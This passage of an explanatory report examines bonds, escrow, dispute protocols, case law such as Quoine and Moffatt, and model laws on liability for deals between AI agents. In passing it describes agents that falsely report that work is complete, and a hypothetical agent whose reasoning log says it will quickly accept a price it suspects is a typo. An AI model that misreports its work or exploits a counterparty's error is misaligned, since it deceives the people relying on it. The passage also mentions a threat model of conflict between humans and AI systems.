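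In a simulated database, restoring backups alone left 5,000 units of uncompensated harm, and Recourse reduced this to 2,470. Payouts account for 1,198 units of the improvement, and refusing some of the harmful actions accounts for the other 1,332. A trusted company holding the deposits did exactly as well as the blockchain version, so the blockchain's only advantage is that neither side has to trust such a company. When nobody challenged false claims, losses rose about fivefold.

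Bonds also favour sellers with money. At a detection probability of 0.5, a small firm doing ten such jobs at once would have to lock up 1,800 dollars. A richer competitor could take on more work without being any more reliable.

Insurance could replace part of the deposit. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Quantifying Trust* for jobs in which an agent handles a user's money before anyone can check the result. Suppose an agent is to exchange 1,000 dollars, the insurer estimates a 1% chance of losing it all, and the seller deposits 200 dollars. The insurer would pay out 0.01 × (1,000 − 200) = 8 dollars on average and might charge the user 10. If the seller refuses to make the deposit, a human must sign to accept the full risk before the job goes ahead.

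Under this arrangement, the problem becomes estimating the chance of failure, which can change whenever a company updates its agent. Hua, Peng and colleagues tested it in a simulation that they did not calibrate to real failure rates. A job like the data cleaning, where the buyer pays only a fee, would get escrow but no insurance, so the buyer would still bear the loss from the misdirected goods.

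### What anyone has built

As of the September version, Sharma knew of no facilitator, buyer or seller exchanging messages under PACT. The project has a program that runs 66 checks on formats, signatures and arithmetic. Sharma will count the experiment as a success if two independently built facilitators can settle contracts through every possible outcome, and as a failure if the bond rule proves unworkable at real prices and checking costs.

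Some related schemes are further along than PACT. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues connected their scheme to two popular agent programs and settled 16 test claims on a public blockchain. Recording a session cost less than a cent and added under 80 milliseconds to each tool call. Because their reserve covers many users at once, a company that knows how to make its agent break a promise could file claims against itself and empty the reserve before real victims can claim. A separate bond for each contract avoids this risk.

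Bindschaedler and colleagues have run Recourse only on a test network and in local simulations. At the highest network fees they consider, settling a claim would cost 278 dollars, or 309 dollars if somebody disputes the claim. Both amounts are more than the price of the whole data job, although the cost would be negligible at the test network's fees.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has a simpler design. The client's money stays in escrow and only an evaluator can mark submitted work as completed, so the design relies on a single judge even more heavily than PACT does. *Reliance Agreements* (Schrock, 2026) drafts signed liability terms that depend on the strength of the evidence that someone authorised an action.

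### Disputes that a test can't settle

PACT has a category for work that a jury judges, but it defines procedures only for three kinds of check that a program can run. None of those checks could determine whether a research memo is good.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), another Internet-Draft, separates the two kinds of dispute. Code decides whether a signature is valid, whether an agent's authority had expired, and whether the agent exceeded its mandate. A panel decides whether the work is good enough, what an unclear specification meant, and whether a file that passes every check is still unfit for its purpose. According to figures Stone cites from Kleros, an online arbitration service, about 40% of cases depend on the meaning of an ambiguous specification.

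Agents can flag a problem, but normally only the company behind an agent can file a dispute. For a complaint about the quality of the 180-dollar file, the procedure would be:

- The buyer has 72 hours to file and pays a fee of 18 dollars, which it gets back if it wins.
- A panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to rule. If it misses the deadline, the buyer gets a refund.
- Either company can appeal within 12 hours for 27 dollars. Four of five new arbitrators must agree, and their ruling is final.

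Disputes over more than 1,000 dollars go to human arbitrators, who have 24 hours to rule. The fees discourage frivolous complaints, but the automatic refund encourages them. The panel already has the file, so a buyer with a weak case can pay 18 dollars and hope that it is too busy to rule. The arbitrators come from a list kept by SwarmSync, Stone's own company.

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft that expired in April 2026, has a narrower scope. It standardises the messages in a dispute: the filing, response, evidence and award. Each event includes the hash of the previous one, so later changes to the record are detectable. The panel can include AI and human judges, and it issues its award as data for software and a document for people. In one sample award, a company must pay 5,000 dollars because its service responded too slowly.

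Kotecha names Consulate, the author's company, as the first service to use the protocol, and lets each service set its own fees and rules for deciding disputes. Enforcement depends on local law. If the 180 dollars is still in escrow, software can carry out an award automatically. If the seller has already been paid and refuses to return the money, the buyer needs a court that will treat the award, or the contract behind it, as binding.

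## Who is bound in law when two programs agree: court cases and the Legal Context Protocol

Before language models could trade, courts had to decide whether companies are bound by deals between their programs. In April 2017, trading programs exchanged digital currency at about 250 times the market price. The companies spent almost three years disputing whether the trades were valid.

### Thirteen trades in an empty market

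In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal heard a dispute that began on a currency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2, a trading firm, used the exchange through a program written by its director, Maxime Boonen.

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders. Quoine made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied, and over the next six days the exchange ran short of orders.
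2. On 19 April, the exchange's software checked the accounts of two traders who had borrowed ether, a digital currency. With so few orders left, it calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program also had too few orders to calculate a price from. It fell back on a price that Boonen had entered for this situation, 10 bitcoin for 1 ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
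4. The programs made 13 trades. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, and received about 3,093 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract.

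Nobody at B2C2 or among the borrowers knew about the trades as they happened. The judges still held that the programs had formed contracts, because the parties had chosen to trade through them and had not reserved a right to review the results.

#### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which lets a court undo a contract if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court can also do so if the other side should have known, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

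Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held that the borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. Even if that kind of mistake could have supported the defence, B2C2 had not known about it. A program with fixed rules does what its programmer set it to do, so the judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events.

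The relevant period runs from when the code is written until the contract is formed, so a trader who learns of a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having written the code innocently.

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. Boonen recognised it himself and emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". No outsider had acquired the bitcoin by then, so reversing the trades would have cost B2C2 only a windfall.

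The majority's rule is more predictable, and it encourages companies to agree on cancellation rules in advance. Mance's rule requires a judge to decide which prices are obviously wrong, which may be hard at twice the market price but is easy at 250 times the market price.

### When a language model sets the price

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

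Suppose the seller's agent in the data job misplaces a decimal point and offers to clean two million records for $1.80. The buyer's agent accepts. The company that trained the buyer's model didn't know about the job, and the buyer's engineer only told the agent to pay less than $200. Neither knew that such an offer would be a mistake. If a court applied the majority's test, the contract would probably stand, although anyone reading the offer would have suspected an error. Mance's test suits language models better because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer who foresaw the price.

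Switching off the randomness in a model's replies would not solve this problem, because nobody would have chosen the price even if the model then gave the same reply to the same text every time.

The case is harder if the buyer's agent writes in its reasoning log that the price is probably a typing error and that it should accept quickly. If a court ignores the log, the buyer profits from an agent that exploits mistakes no employee noticed, but treating the log as the company's knowledge gives companies a reason not to keep logs. The *Quoine* ruling does not settle which approach is right. It would be more useful against a buyer whose engineer had told the agent to look for misplaced decimal points, because the engineer would then be trying to exploit mistakes.

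Some lawyers doubt that such a deal is a contract. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* asks whether a user intends terms that an AI set using its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On this view, "Get this file cleaned cheaply" might be too vague. But if that excused the buyer, companies could escape bad deals by giving their agents vaguer instructions.

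### What legislation settles

Legislation mostly does not require a human to review a contract. Section 14 of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026, cites the Act as evidence that contract law has long accommodated automated deals. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary contract law, so it would not settle what happens to the $1.80 offer.

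The Model Law on Automated Contracting is more detailed. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. It expressly covers systems that are not deterministic. The text and guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published answer five questions:

| Question | Answer in the Model Law |
|---|---|
| Is a contract invalid because no person reviewed it? | Not for that reason alone |
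| Can the terms be in computer code, or depend on changing data? | Yes |
| Whose action is it when a system makes an offer? | The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this; otherwise it is the action of the person who used the system for that purpose |
| Does a surprising result change whose action it is? | No, but an optional article may stop the other side from relying on it |
| Can a company excuse a breach because its system committed it? | Not for that reason alone |

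The third answer concerns attribution, which means linking an action to a person. If the seller's agent runs on a rented model, the offer belongs to the seller because the seller used the model to make it. In less obvious cases, a court would consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution is normally the first step in deciding who pays for any harm, but it does not settle that question.

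The optional article, Article 8, deals with unexpected actions. The other side cannot rely on an action if two things are true:

- The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this party did not expect it.

The $1.80 offer probably meets both conditions, so the buyer could not enforce it. An offer of $140 would be low but plausible, so the seller would have to honour it.

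Article 8 might also have led to Mance's result in *Quoine*. The borrowers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. It is less clear whether B2C2 "could reasonably be expected to have known" this when nobody there was watching the trades. B2C2 could also have relied on the exchange's irreversibility clause, because the parties' agreement overrides Article 8.

The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a system acts for it, but left this to judges. The question about the reasoning log therefore remains open even in a country that enacts the whole Model Law.

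There is little evidence on whether any country has enacted UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of which countries have adopted its texts has no column for this law in the edition of 1 September 2026, so it doesn't show whether any country has done so. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that this text aims to help member countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL laws, but the Commonwealth law is also only a template.

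Companies can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard clauses for this purpose. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the draft of 28 May 2026.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

A company can also owe money for what its software tells people, even if the software makes no contract. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024, arose after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications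 after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with that policy.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

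Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision. Air Canada also offered little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy of them, so a better-prepared company might do better.

If the seller's agent in the data job reports that every record is clean when half are not, the buyer could make a similar claim. But the buyer is a company that could have tested the file, and agents often make false reports like this. A court might therefore find it less reasonable for the buyer to rely on the report than for a grieving passenger to rely on an airline's website.

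### Who should answer for an agent

An AI agent cannot be liable today because it is not a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A company is a legal person even though it is not human. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a buyer who won a judgment against it would collect nothing. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Lawyers also use "agent" for a person who acts for another, such as an estate agent, but a program does not gain that legal status by being called an agent.

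#### The company that deploys the agent

The simplest rule makes the deployer, the company that puts the agent into use, responsible for what the agent does. The deployer chooses the agent's task, sets its limits and profits from its work, and the injured party usually knows who the deployer is. This rule also gives the deployer a reason to test the agent and restrict what it can do.

The main objection is that the deployer may have little control over the cause of a failure. Suppose a model's developer releases an update that makes the model skip rows in long files. A small data-cleaning firm that rents the model can't inspect it and may not notice the change until customers complain. If the firm bears all the losses, the developer has a weaker reason to prevent them.

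#### Sharing liability with the developer

Making the developer pay part of the loss would strengthen that reason. The Model Law leaves room for this because it does not affect a user's claims against the company that supplied the system. Courts may also hold suppliers liable, so a supplier can't assume that only its customers will be liable for what its software does. In July 2024, a US federal judge let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That ruling was preliminary and concerned employment law.

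It is often hard to prove what went wrong. The skipped rows might come from the model, the seller's instructions, the code around the model or the buyer's file. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. If the law made developers pay for the harm from every use, they might raise prices or refuse to serve small firms. A buyer that had to sue both companies over 180 dollars would probably give up.

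The law could avoid this last problem by making the deployer compensate the buyer and then letting the deployer recover from the developer. PACT uses the same order for subcontractors. This approach works only if the deployer can pay and its contract with the developer doesn't exclude the claim.

#### Letting an AI system make its own contracts

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a more radical change in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let some advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They worry that humans and powerful AI systems with different goals may come into conflict, which they model as a prisoner's dilemma where defecting means attacking the other side. If courts enforced contracts between them, the two sides could make many small trades, and each would lose future gains by attacking.

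This argument applies only to an AI system that has lasting goals and cares about what it owns. A data-cleaning agent that exists for one job may not meet either condition, so fining it might not change its behaviour. The law would also have to decide what counts as one system. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model and one copy signs a contract, the debtor could be that copy, all the copies or the model's weights.

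Giving agents legal capacity could also help companies avoid liability. A seller could give its agent 18 dollars, let the agent sign in its own name and tell the buyer to recover its losses from the agent. Compulsory insurance or a minimum deposit would reduce this risk, but much of the buyer's protection would then come from the insurance or deposit, and neither requires the agent to be a legal person. A company can already place an agent's business in a subsidiary with limited liability.

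For current agents, the most practical of these rules is to hold the deployer liable and let it claim against the developer. Someone with assets has to pay, and the injured party doesn't have to investigate how a model works. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for much more independent systems, and it would need safeguards so that the people who profit from those systems still pay for the harm the systems cause.

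### The Legal Context Protocol

Even when the law is clear about who is responsible, a buyer has to prove what the seller promised. The American Arbitration Association, a large US dispute-resolution provider, and Integra Ledger, which makes blockchain software for legal documents, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026 to help with this. It standardises how agents find a seller's terms and how both sides can later show which terms applied.

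A company that uses the protocol publishes a short file at a fixed location on its website. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, in its version from May 2026, makes only the first of these entries compulsory:

| Entry | Required | In the data job |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Yes | The location of the seller's terms, as a file the buyer can download |
| Hash | No | The string computed from that file |
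| Acceptance | No | Whether the buyer has to accept the terms expressly |
| Dispute resolution | No | Arbitration under named rules, with New York as the jurisdiction |

The terms must be a separate file because a web page can change from one visit to the next. When the companies use the hash, a purchase works like this:

1. The buyer's agent downloads the terms for this job, computes their hash and compares it with the one the seller quoted.
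2. If the hashes match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays 180 dollars, and the payment record includes the hash.
3. Each company keeps its own copy of the terms, which it can check against that hash in a dispute.

If the seller later produces terms that exclude foreign addresses, the buyer can show that the terms attached to the payment had no such exclusion. But nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, so the buyer can show this only if it or someone else kept a copy. A company that publishes only the compulsory entry provides no hash, which leaves the buyer with much weaker evidence.

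The American Arbitration Association says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". A court may still find that the buyer's agent had no authority to accept, that a term is unlawful or that one side made a mistake. The hash doesn't show whether the seller cleaned the file. The protocol runs alongside the payment and can't block it, so it wouldn't stop a bad purchase.

The Legal Context Protocol could have helped with only part of the dispute in *Quoine*. If Quoine had put its right to cancel "aberrant" trades in a terms file that every trader's program had to accept, it would have had much better evidence that users had notice of the clause. But the companies disagreed about the legal effect of the 13 trades, not their price or quantity, and a hash would not have settled that disagreement.

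#### Choosing the law and the forum

Before buying, an agent can check the entry on dispute resolution to see where it would have to bring a claim. The entry can also include a hash of the arbitration clause, which lets the agent check the clause against a published standard text.

This choice matters most when the companies are in different countries. UNCITRAL's overview lists most of the world's countries as parties to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A buyer that wins an arbitration in New York could therefore ask a court in the seller's country to collect the money. But a clause can also work against the buyer if it requires a hearing on another continent, where the buyer can't afford to pursue its claim. Agents should therefore check where disputes will be heard as carefully as they check the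 price.

#### The sponsors and the evidence of use

The American Arbitration Association could gain business if agents routinely accept arbitration clauses. Several founding contributors run blockchains or payment services and would also benefit from more trade between agents. The design limits this conflict of interest because the standard is free for anyone to use, lets a company name any forum for disputes, and doesn't require a blockchain. The sponsors have also designed its governance so that a neutral foundation can take over.

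The launch announcement names Google, IBM and Wayfair among the contributors, but contributors may not use the standard themselves. The announcement does not give figures for how many companies publish the file, how many purchases use the hash or how many disputes have been decided with it. It also cites a Gartner forecast that AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. This forecast is weak evidence of present demand, because connected agents were still rare among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026.

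### What a court can do that software cannot

Suppose the two companies in the data job raise the seller's liability cap to 50,000 dollars but leave the bond at 18 dollars. Software can't enforce most of this promise, but a court can order the seller to pay from its other assets, if it has any. This makes the promise worth something without tying up 50,000 dollars for every job.

Companies still need to negotiate such a term even if they can go to court. If the contract caps liability at 180 dollars, a court will often uphold the cap between two companies, although many legal systems make exceptions for fraud. The law can do more for people who never signed the contract. For example, a customer whose address leaks may have a claim under data protection law.

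A court can also consider circumstances that nobody wrote into the code. The programs in *Quoine* ran as programmed, and the trades settled automatically. Only people could consider whether the trades should stand, and most of the judges decided that they should.

Resolving these disputes takes time and money. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision about two flights, from a tribunal set up to be quick and cheap. Even after the appeal in *Quoine*, the courts had not decided how much Quoine owed. Moffatt's tribunal fees were 125 Canadian dollars, about a fifth of the damages. Similar fees would be about half of a 180-dollar claim, and although the winner may recover them, it usually won't be compensated for its time.

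The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, a guide to its more advanced uses, describes resolving disputes after a failure as uneconomic when payments are frequent and small. It suggests instead having a trusted program compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. For larger commitments, it suggests escrow, and for long relationships, it suggests settling accounts regularly or keeping a list of sellers to avoid.

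These methods can still miss a seller that cheats many buyers a little. Suppose a company's agent buys 20,000 address checks at one cent each, and the seller invents a tenth of the answers. The company loses 20 dollars, which is too little to sue over. If 10,000 companies make the same purchase, the seller takes 200,000 dollars for invented answers. A regulator or a group claim could recover that money, but only if somebody notices that the answers are wrong.
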